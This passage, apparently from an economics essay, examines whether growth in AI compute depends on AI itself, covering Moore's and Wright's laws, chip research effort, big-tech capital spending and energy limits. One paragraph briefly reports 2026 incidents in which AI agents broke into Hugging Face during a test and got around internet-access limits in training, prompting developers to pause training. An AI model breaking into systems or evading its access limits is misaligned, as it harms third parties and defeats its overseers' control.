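Bara assumes that some physical tasks are impossible to automate, but his only evidence is the difficulty of robotics so far. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robot can clearly do the task, but whether it is reliable enough depends on what happens to the other 4% of parts. The report also gives no costs to compare with a worker's wage.

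### Work kept for people, and new work

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that a society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge. In their model, enough nostalgic jobs keep labour scarce, so wages can keep rising after full automation becomes technically possible. They also find that deliberately slowing automation can benefit workers considerably, but that the economy loses a growing amount of output as a result.

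One can fit such jobs into the index by treating them as too complex for any machine. This works mathematically, but complexity then no longer measures the FLOP a task requires. For example, if a parliament allowed automated judges in traffic cases, a block of tasks would immediately become available to machines with no change in compute.

Many other jobs combine computer work with dealing with people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers AI close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of their many tasks. For example, AI could do all of an estate agent's paperwork and still be unable to show buyers round a house.

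New tasks also keep appearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting toward new combinations of skills. AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work, and growth in one kind of project doesn't show that freelancers earn more overall.

New combinations of old skills fit Korinek and Suh's view that new jobs only recombine existing elementary tasks. If machines can do all of those tasks, they can do the new jobs too. But this argument is useful for forecasting only if the list of tasks includes the work of combining them. Korinek and Suh include it in their example of the economics teacher, who does everything else "while keeping track of the plan". That work could be the last part of the job to be automated, and the self-contained projects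 in current benchmarks hardly test it.

### Do tasks fall in a single order?

If a single index determines which tasks can be automated, a machine that can do a difficult task should also be able to do every easier one. Testing this requires an estimate of each task's difficulty that is independent of the order in which machines master them. One such estimate multiplies the time a person needs for the task by the brain's computing speed. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, an hour's work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a ten-hour job takes ten times as much, so machines should master the shorter job first.

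METR finds that models generally succeed less often on longer software tasks, which is why it can summarise a model by its time horizon. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index, but the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models take minutes to finish digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

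Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game has no time limit on moves, so a model can use any amount of compute on each one. In a real-time game, the model has to act before the situation changes. Two games that need the same total FLOP can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, because the total doesn't measure how quickly the machine has to do the computation.

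The order in which models master tasks also varies between models. Kan and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of high-value work but found it bad at software engineering, usually one of language models' strongest skills. Developers' choices about which skills to train can change which tasks a model masters first, whatever its compute.

A defender of the index could reply, perhaps correctly, that human working time is the wrong measure of complexity, and that transcribing music must need more machine computation than it appears to. But if the only evidence for a task's complexity is that machines haven't mastered it, the index can't predict the order in which tasks will be automated, because it would fit any order. Complexity also changes as methods improve, as it did in chess, so even a correct ranking of tasks can become outdated.

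The longer record of automation gives the index little support either. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Moore's law implies a roughly 1,000-fold increase in transistors per chip over those twenty years. If automation had been moving into new kinds of work, the features that distinguish automated jobs should have changed. Scholl and Hanson found that 25 job features explained about 55% of the variation in automation, and that the best predictors stayed the same throughout. Jobs had become more automated because they had changed in ways that suited existing kinds of automation. Increases in automation also did not predict changes in pay or employment.

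The reports give experts' impressions of whole jobs, so they might not reflect the automation of small parts of a job. They also end before language models came into wide use. Repeating the analysis with reports from the 2020s would show whether AI has begun to automate different kinds of work.

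## Is growth in compute independent of AI?

Growth in compute is exogenous to a model if it would be the same whatever happened to the things the model predicts. One way to check is to change a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that machines will be able to do 40% of tasks in 2030. If the share turned out to be 20% or 80%, would companies buy a different number of chips in 2031? If they would, growth in compute is endogenous. With *C* for compute and *X* for anything the model predicts, such as output, wages or the share of tasks automated, exogeneity requires

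$$\frac{\partial}{\partial X}\left(\frac{d \log C}{dt}\right) = 0$$

Whether growth passes this test doesn't depend on how steady it is. It depends partly on what the model covers. A model of wages in one small town can safely take compute as given, because nothing that happens there affects how many chips the world makes. Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's cover the whole economy, including the companies that pay for the chips.

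Better hardware accounts for between a quarter and a third of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for most of the rest. Both could depend on how well AI does.

### The research behind better chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They inferred the number of researchers from spending. In the working-paper version, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of male graduates to get the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, a period over which they assumed that density doubled every two years.

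The increase in research depends on which research counts. It is 8-fold if each firm's budget is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an early draft, objects that constant exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more density than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't affect whether growth in compute is exogenous, which depends on what would have happened if the industry had done less research.

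Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms gives a rough answer when applied to chips. With *A* for density and *S* for research effort,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{S}{A^{\beta}}$$

Density grew by 35% a year in natural logarithms and research effort by 6.7%. Growth in density can be steady only if *S* and *A*^β grow equally fast, so *β* is 0.067 divided by 0.35, or about 0.19. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would then have increased about 1,200-fold by 2014 instead of 3.4 million-fold, and by the end it would have been doubling every 7.7 years. The equation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate one another's work, so that progress rises with *S* to the power of 0.75, the increase would have been about 3,000-fold. On either assumption, most of the growth in density since 1971 required growth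 in research effort.

Chip companies pay for research out of what they earn, so growth in computing power depended on people buying more chips every year. AI had little effect on this growth for most of this period, since AI laboratories used very little computing power until the 1990s. Growth up to about 2010 therefore depended on the economy but was very nearly exogenous to AI, so a model of AI could take it as given.

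It is no longer safe to assume that compute grows independently of AI, because AI developers have become some of the chip industry's most important customers. If their spending stopped growing, the research budgets that depend on it might stop growing too. Demand for phones and other devices might support enough research to keep chips improving, but in the equation above, halving the growth of research eventually halves the growth of density.

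Feedback from computing to chip design is much older than modern AI. Engineers once drew circuits by hand, and each new generation of chips required much more of this work. Electronic design automation, software that lays out and checks circuits, solved this problem. The blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (The Shape of Code, 2022) argues that without such software the number of transistors on a chip would have peaked in the early 1980s at about 150,000. Transistors would still have shrunk, because smaller ones let a manufacturer cut more chips from each wafer. The figure of 150,000 is one blogger's estimate, but it is hard to see how people could have laid out billions of transistors by hand.

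### A forecast that became a target

Moore's law also helped set the pace it describes. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how the industry came to plan around the forecast. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 version. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graph in *Science* and *Scientific American*.

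Moore had plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what was possible, and left a gap from 1965 to 1968 because no product came that close. Noyce's articles dropped this qualification, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Firms then began to schedule production around the trend. Foreign competition and standard products kept up the pace, and Mollick calculates that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

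From 1992 the industry had a formal roadmap. In a mailing-list post, David Alan Grier (2012), who studies technology policy, recommended the roadmap's preface for its account of how the industry adopted Moore's law as a goal. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, design software and test equipment, all from different companies. A shared schedule helps these companies avoid being ready two years early, when they would have nobody to sell to, or two years late, when they would lose their customers. The Computer History Museum's *2015* timeline entry describes the law as a benchmark that chip companies thought they had to meet to stay ahead of their competitors.

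The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, accepts that technologies can follow persistent patterns but finds it ambiguous to call them "natural". In a passage that Mollick quotes, he complains that economists and sociologists study the effects of Moore's law but treat its causes as outside their fields. A model with an exogenous growth rate likewise includes the effects of growth but not its causes.

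Wally Rhines, a chip-industry executive, holds nearly the opposite view. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports his argument that costs fall along a learning curve, however engineers achieve the reductions. On this reading, isolated Soviet engineers would also have cut costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace. Even if the decline is inevitable, a forecaster can't predict a date without knowing its pace.

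A shared target can explain why transistor density grew so steadily while research effort rose 18-fold. If firms aim to double density every two years and hire as many people as that takes, effort varies with the difficulty of the task, and the growth rate looks like a constant of nature. The rate stays constant only while the industry can afford the extra effort.

### Progress with time or with production

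An older rule makes the growth of production explicit. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. Moore's law, in the loose sense of a steady fall in cost, makes cost depend on the date alone. With *y* for the cost of one unit, *x* for cumulative production and *t* for time, the two rules are

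$$\text{Moore: } y = B e^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } y = D x^{-w}$$

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* equals *x*₀ times e^{gt}. Solving this for *t* and putting the result into Moore's rule gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\log\frac{x}{x_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = B\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's rule with *w* equal to *m*/*g*. As long as production grows at a constant rate, the two rules fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Their predictions differ when the growth rate changes. If *g* halves, Wright's rule predicts that cost will fall half as fast, while Moore's predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate.

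In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and several other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They repeatedly fitted every rule to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and measured the error. Wright's rule forecast best, but Moore's was close behind. The error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

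The two rules nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combines time and production, but they could not separate the two influences in the data. The combined rule fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the time rule and the production rule usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

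A good fit to Wright's rule doesn't show that production lowers costs, because low costs also raise production. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun gives an example from an imaginary energy industry. Costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20% cut in price doubles demand. Cumulative production then doubles every two years. A plot of cost against cumulative production shows a perfect learning curve, with costs falling 20% per doubling, even though production did nothing to lower them. Data on computing have the same problem, since people buy more computing when it gets cheaper.

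Separating the two directions requires a case in which production changed for some reason other than price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the war required, largely regardless of price, and output rose steeply and then fell. For example, Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet labour hours per car kept falling.

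Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with the passage of time. Time accounted for 33% of the fall in 152 series on labour productivity, 60% in data on the unit costs of more than 500 products, and 54% in indices of contract prices. They concluded that production and time mattered about equally.

The result is less secure for contract prices. When Lafond and colleagues gave each product category its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the data were too imprecise to rule it out. They also had no monthly figures for research on each product, so some of the benefit they credit to experience may come from research that grew alongside it. Their time trend is exogenous only in the sense that it covers everything that lowered costs other than making more of the same product. That could include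 improvements that the war brought to industry generally. They looked for such an effect from total war spending and found no consistent one.

The split found for wartime products such as armoured cars may not apply to microchips, but it still shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table shows how many times cheaper computing becomes over the next ten years, assuming that its cost has been halving every two years while cumulative production doubled every year.

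| Production over the next ten years | Moore: time only | Wright: production only | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production doubles every six months | 32 | 1,024 | 181 |
| Cumulative production keeps doubling every year | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Cumulative production doubles every two years | 32 | 5.7 | 13 |
| Annual production stops growing | 32 | 2.8 | 9.5 |

The first column represents the assumption that hardware growth is independent of AI. It matches the other columns only in the row where nothing changes, whereas forecasts of transformative AI largely predict change. AI chips may eventually provide a better test of the assumption, because growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed sharply since 2023. But new chips take years to develop, so price-performance figures through 2025 can't show much of the response to that slowdown.

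### Spending and what AI earns

Spending is harder to treat as exogenous than hardware is. Companies buy AI chips because they expect AI to make money, and an economic model of automation predicts how much money AI makes.

*GATE* models the loop from output to investment and back to compute with a single imaginary planner, who divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, chip factories, data centres, other equipment, and research on hardware and software. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, and the model can include limits on energy.

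A much simpler version shows how strong the loop is. Suppose a constant share of output goes into compute, and the price of compute falls at rate *m*. Compute then grows at the rate of output plus *m*. Let *θ* be the percentage increase in output from 1% more compute, and *κ* the same for other capital, which grows as fast as output. Leaving out population growth and other new technology gives

$$g_C = g_Y + m, \qquad g_Y = \theta g_C + \kappa g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_C = \frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa-\theta}\,m$$

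In Hanson's example, before machines take over human labour, *κ* is 0.5 and *θ* is 0.02, so compute grows only 1.04 times as fast as its price falls and ignoring the loop causes almost no error. Afterwards, *θ* is 0.27 and compute grows 2.2 times as fast as its price falls. A fixed path for compute that is nearly right today would therefore be badly wrong in the economy these models are meant to predict.

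Real spending on AI has risen much faster than output, so its share of output has not been constant. Investors have been paying for expected earnings, as they did when chip sales jumped after the release of ChatGPT.

The standard version of *GATE* represents expectations by giving its planner perfect foresight, so investment can rise before AI has paid for any of it. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute automation requires and lets it revise its estimate with experience. Another makes the planner undervalue research that benefits others, as private companies tend to do. The model calculates what well-informed investment would look like, but it has to assume how strongly actual investors respond to a good or bad year for AI.

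### AI that helps to design chips

AI can also speed up the growth of compute by doing research, as in Davidson's model. Suppose machines take over a share *f* of research tasks at negligible cost, and a project needs every task in fixed proportions. Researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks and complete the project up to 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 20% of the tasks makes research up to 1.25 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it up to 10 times as fast.

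If chip research sped up by a factor of 1.25, density would at first double every 1.6 years instead of every two. The gain would then fade, because denser chips make the next doubling harder. *f* would have to keep rising to keep growth high. Raising *f* from 20% to 90% would multiply research effort by eight. The chip industry took about 31 years to increase its research effort that much, at the average rate Bloom and colleagues found. If AI produced the same increase in five years, hardware progress would be much faster than any historical trend.

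Evidence from 2025 shows the loop working on a small scale. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. The agent also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but it equals only about six days of growth in price-performance at the recent rate of 49% a year.

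Agents have improved a lot since then, and by Anthropic's own rating Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. But most of that work is on software. Chip research also depends on physical experiments, and a test wafer takes weeks or months to pass through a factory, however quickly an AI designed it. AI is therefore likely to speed up progress in algorithms, and so in effective compute, well before it speeds up progress in hardware.

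### Export controls and pauses

Governments can also change the path of compute growth. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it extended the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the original limits.

The effect of export controls depends on whose compute one is forecasting. While customers outside China want more chips than Nvidia can supply, blocking a sale to a Chinese company mostly sends the chip to another buyer, so China's compute grows more slowly but the world's total hardly changes. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are more likely to reduce the world's total, because Chinese factories then make fewer advanced chips.

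A policy can change how fast compute grows without making that growth endogenous. If a government taxed all imports to raise revenue, chips would get more expensive, but for reasons outside a model of AI. The export controls do make growth in compute endogenous, because American officials justified them partly by what AI could do for China's armed forces. Expectations about AI's capabilities therefore slowed the growth of compute in China.

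In 2026 developers held back from using compute they already had. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access.

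These pauses had little effect on compute over several years. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a two-week delay leaves it about 6% below where it would otherwise have been. The pauses matter more as evidence about whether growth in compute is independent of AI. The developers owned the chips and had the money to run them, but they stopped because of how their AI systems had behaved. A forecaster who counted chips would have missed the pauses, since the number of chips kept growing.

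### When a fixed path is good enough

Over a year or two, it is reasonable to treat the stock of compute as given. A data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip factory several years, so what happens to AI in spring can hardly change how many chips exist by autumn. When demand surged in 2026, for example, suppliers could not add chips fast enough to meet it, and rents rose instead. An index of operations per dollar can't be treated as given even over this period, because it responded to demand for AI within weeks.

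Fixing the path of compute growth also lets a modeller study one thing at a time. Korinek and Suh could compare thick-tailed and bounded task distributions because the automation index grew identically in both. If it had grown faster in one scenario, readers could not have told which difference caused wages to collapse. In Restrepo's account of the economy after AGI, a mistake about the growth rate of compute changes when that economy arrives but not what it looks like. Such a mistake also doesn't affect predictions about the order in which tasks are automated, provided that algorithms don't change the ranking of tasks.

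Assuming that compute grows independently of AI is a serious problem when the question depends on how investment in compute would respond to a change. A model with this assumption can't estimate how a tax on chips would affect wages, because the tax would change investment and the model doesn't let investment affect compute. It also can't show whether AI would lead to explosive growth through investment in its own hardware, because the assumption rules this out. The assumption is also a poor basis for forecasting dates more than a few years away, because companies have time to build or cancel new factories by then.

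The error can go in either direction. If AI earns more than investors expected, they buy more chips and chipmakers do more research, so compute grows faster than the fixed path and the forecast dates are too late. If AI earns less than expected, the dates are too early. Feedback enlarges the original surprise in both cases. Suppose a 10% shortfall in AI's earnings leads to 5% less compute, which reduces earnings by another 2.5%. If the cycle continues at the same rate, the total shortfall approaches 13.3%. Forecasts that treat compute as exogenous therefore have ranges that are too narrow at both ends.

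Unusually capable AI also prompts pauses and export controls, which have the opposite effect. They can leave compute below the fixed path just when AI is advancing faster than expected.

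## How long can compute keep growing exponentially?

Growth in compute can slow because chips stop improving or because buyers stop increasing their spending on them. At recent rates of improvement, today's kind of chip will probably reach its physical limits in one or two decades. Spending could falter as early as 2027, because the largest buyers already spend more on data centres and equipment than their businesses bring in.

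### How small can transistors get?

Gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's control electrode to the next, is about 48 nm in the "3 nm" generation of chips. Process names such as "3 nm" no longer describe the size of anything on a chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2022 industry roadmap, which projected that gate pitch would fall only to 38 nm by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in a given area, a rate of one doubling every 22 years.

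Physical limits allow transistor density to grow further than the roadmap projects. The three authors treat 2.5 nm as the smallest conceivable pitch, based on a gate no wider than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal. This leaves room for about 370 times as many transistors, or 17 years of growth if density doubles every two years. Less optimistic estimates of the smallest workable gate leave room for only ten times as many, or less than seven years of growth at the same rate.

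Progress has slowed first in memory. Processors keep the numbers they are working on in small memory cells next to the arithmetic circuits, and these cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, used cells of 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5 nm process and the main version of its 3 nm process. Its 2 nm process made this memory only about a tenth denser.

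If memory takes up 40% of a chip and stops shrinking, halving the area of everything else reduces the chip to 70% of its original size, and halving it again reduces the chip to 55%. Two generations then give a 1.8-fold gain in density instead of a fourfold one, and the total gain can never exceed 2.5-fold. Designers can avoid this limit by stacking the memory on a separate layer, but that adds cost and makes the chip harder to cool.

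### The energy floor

Heat may be a tighter limit than size. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the least energy that a chip of the present kind could use for one arithmetic operation:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\,L\,N\,V^2$$

The first term covers switching transistors, where *Q*ₛ is the energy lost in each switch and *N*ₜ is the number of switches per operation. The second covers charging the wires between them, where *N* is the number of wires charged per operation, *L* is their average length, *C*ₗ is their capacitance per metre and *V* is the voltage.

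Wires probably use more energy than transistors do, and their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The energy wires use scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 volts would cut that energy 49-fold. But at very low voltages transistors leak too much current for the work they do, and 0.1 volts is an optimistic floor.

Nobody knows most of these quantities well. The number of switches per operation, for example, could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from such ranges. Their central estimate is that chips can become about 207 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

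The energy efficiency of GPUs has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 21 years from the H100's launch in 2022, so progress would stop around 2043. The lower end of the range gives 2037 and the upper end 2049.

This also limits how cheap computing can get. At American industrial prices in 2023, five years of electricity for a $30,000 H100 cost about $3,000. With chips 207 times as efficient, the same computation would need about $14.50 of electricity. Even if those chips were free, computing would be at most about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100, unless electricity got cheaper too. If price-performance grew 49% a year, it would reach that limit in 19 years.

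Landauer's limit lies much further off. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses the equivalent of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for an operation on 4-bit numbers. If each operation erased 30 bits, the limit would allow a 500,000-fold improvement, or 51 years at the recent rate. Ordinary circuits can't get that far, because storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy and the wires use energy as well.

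### New designs and current roadmaps

The 207-fold estimate covers only one kind of hardware. It leaves out optical and analogue computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of losing it as heat. Reversible circuits could in principle get below Landauer's limit because they avoid erasing information. None of these technologies has yet replaced ordinary digital arithmetic in leading AI chips, so a forecaster who relies on them is assuming that at least one will become practical in time to keep compute growing.

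Better use of existing transistors is more likely to sustain growth. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can complete in a clock cycle, while a bare multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves this kind of arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. *Moore's Law, past and future* credits specialised designs and better software with making up for part of the slowdown over the past two decades. But designers can remove a chip's overhead only once, and each step makes the chip less useful for other work.

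The next generations of chip manufacturing offer modest gains. In April 2025 TSMC announced that its A14 process would enter production in 2028, about three years after its 2 nm process. The company promised up to 30% less power at the same speed and at least 20% more logic in the same area. At that pace energy efficiency doubles about every six years and logic density about every eleven. To keep doubling efficiency every 2.7 years, chip designers would have to supply more than half of the improvement.

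### Earlier announcements of the end

People have long been announcing the end of Moore's law. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reported a joke by Peter Lee of Microsoft Research that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The article predicted that the end would come soon, since a transistor in Intel's 2015 Skylake chips was only about 100 atoms across. Brooks's *The End of Moore's Law* declared the law over after fifty years.

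In *The End of More*, Blank (2018) dated the end of Moore's law to GlobalFoundries' decision to abandon its 7 nm process, which left only TSMC and Samsung making leading-edge chips for other companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also called Moore's law dead in January 2019. In *Moore's Law Ending?*, Aitken reported a widespread belief that the FinFET, the standard transistor design of the time, could not get below 5 nm without a major rethink, and that even 5 nm might be too expensive.

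TSMC began mass production at 5 nm in 2020 and at 3 nm in 2022, both with FinFET transistors, and changed the transistor design only for its 2 nm process in 2025. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose 37-fold between 2016 and 2025.

Some announcements of the end of Moore's law were correct about transistors. Kressel, writing for the OECD, made the narrower claim that density could not keep rising at its historical pace, and TSMC's figures for its A14 process support this. But these claims were a poor guide to how much computing people would be able to buy, because designers found other ways to improve chips. Some of these, such as representing numbers with fewer bits, are nearly exhausted.

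### What the largest buyers can afford

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent a combined $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly data centres and chips, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned as of January.

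An increase from $410 billion to $725 billion is 77% in a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the four companies' spending is about 0.6% of it. If spending kept growing at 77% a year, the time until it reached a tenth of today's world output would be

$$n = \frac{\log\,(12{,}000/725)}{\log 1.77} \approx 4.9 \text{ years}$$

The economy would grow in the meantime. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.4% in 2027. Growth at that rate would delay the date when spending passes a tenth of output by only about four months, so it would still fall in 2031. The world invests only about a quarter of its output. Four companies could hardly take two fifths of all investment unless AI had already transformed the economy.

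The companies' own finances will probably limit growth much sooner. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. Their capital expenditures doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding that cash for the first time in records going back to 2011. The companies had already cut share buybacks by 83%.

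If cash and spending both kept growing at those rates, the shortfall would rise from $14 billion to about $410 billion in the first nine months of 2027. Ending all dividends and buybacks would save only about $50 billion, so the companies would have to borrow most of the rest or sell shares. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimates the direct debt of these five and CoreWeave, a smaller data-centre company, at roughly $460 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). A year on the present path could therefore nearly double that debt. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes a sharp fall in technology shares on 30 October partly to this spending.

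Even so, Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably increase their spending to a trillion dollars in 2027, and Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. But that increase, from $725 billion, would be 38%, half the growth rate of 2026.

The table shows how fast compute would grow at different rates of spending growth if price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year.

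| Growth of spending per year | Growth of compute per year | Doubling time | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77%, as in 2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 7 |
| 38%, to reach a trillion dollars in 2027 | 2.1-fold | 12 months | 10 |
| 29%, as fast as the companies' cash | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 11 |
| 3.4%, as fast as the world economy | 1.5-fold | 19 months | 16 |

The first row matches the growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts at 2.6-fold over the past year. In the last row, compute grows only a little faster than hardware improves. If hardware improvement also slowed to the 3.7-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs, compute would double about every three years.

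The installed stock of chips would slow down more gradually than purchases. Suppose purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and then grow only 1.54-fold a year. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, because each year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before. A forecaster watching the stock would therefore see the slowdown late. The delays to distant time horizons in Whitfill and colleagues' model suggest that the effect on AI systems would take even longer to appear.

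### Electricity, memory and factories

The supply of chips and power limits how much compute companies can add, however much they spend. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity it was getting from other companies was delayed, according to Fitzgerald. Mint describes shortages of memory chips, fibre-optic cable, electric power and land for data centres.

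Electricity could limit how long computing power keeps growing exponentially. In January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million H100s, which at 700 watts each would draw about 10 gigawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the power needed grows 1.9-fold a year. By this rough calculation, the chips would draw about 280 gigawatts after five years, more than half the average electricity consumption of the United States.

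Electricity is still a small part of the cost of running an AI chip, so AI companies can afford to outbid most other users. But paying more won't get them a new power station or grid connection by next year. Power therefore mostly limits how fast compute can grow, and it would be less of a constraint if the build-out were slower.

AI chips need memory in proportion to their computing power, and only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. New memory factories take years to build, and in the meantime a shortage raises prices. Part of the recorded growth in capital expenditures therefore reflects higher memory prices rather than more memory.

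Chip factories keep getting more expensive because the cost of their tools doubles about every four years. If total spending on factories grew only as fast as the world economy, the number of new ones it could pay for would halve about every five years. Each would produce better chips than the last, but fewer companies could afford to stay in the business. Blank saw this happen in 2018, when GlobalFoundries dropped out.

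### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That rate is faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s (twofold a year) or the growth of solar capacity in the 2000s (1.5-fold). The report considered constraints from electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency. Latency is the minimum time each training step takes, no matter how many chips share the work, and it limits how much computation fits into a run of a given length.

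*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so reaching that level would require a 400-fold increase. Training compute would reach it in early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if it grew fourfold. If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, and developers neither used a larger share of their chips for training nor made runs longer, it would take until about 2039.

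In 2025, Epoch AI returned to the question in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030 but would need unprecedented infrastructure. Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the largest buyers of that infrastructure, commissioned the analysis, but the forecast has held up so far.

Research from 2026 focuses more on supply. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to process them. Software can close part of this gap. By November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

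Leading developers can also take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A training run that used every AI chip in the world for three months, at a little under half their rated speed, would take about 100 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If the compute used in the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run would need every chip in less than seven years. In practice, its growth would have to slow earlier, because chips are also needed to run the models for users.

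### Error bands for a ten-year forecast

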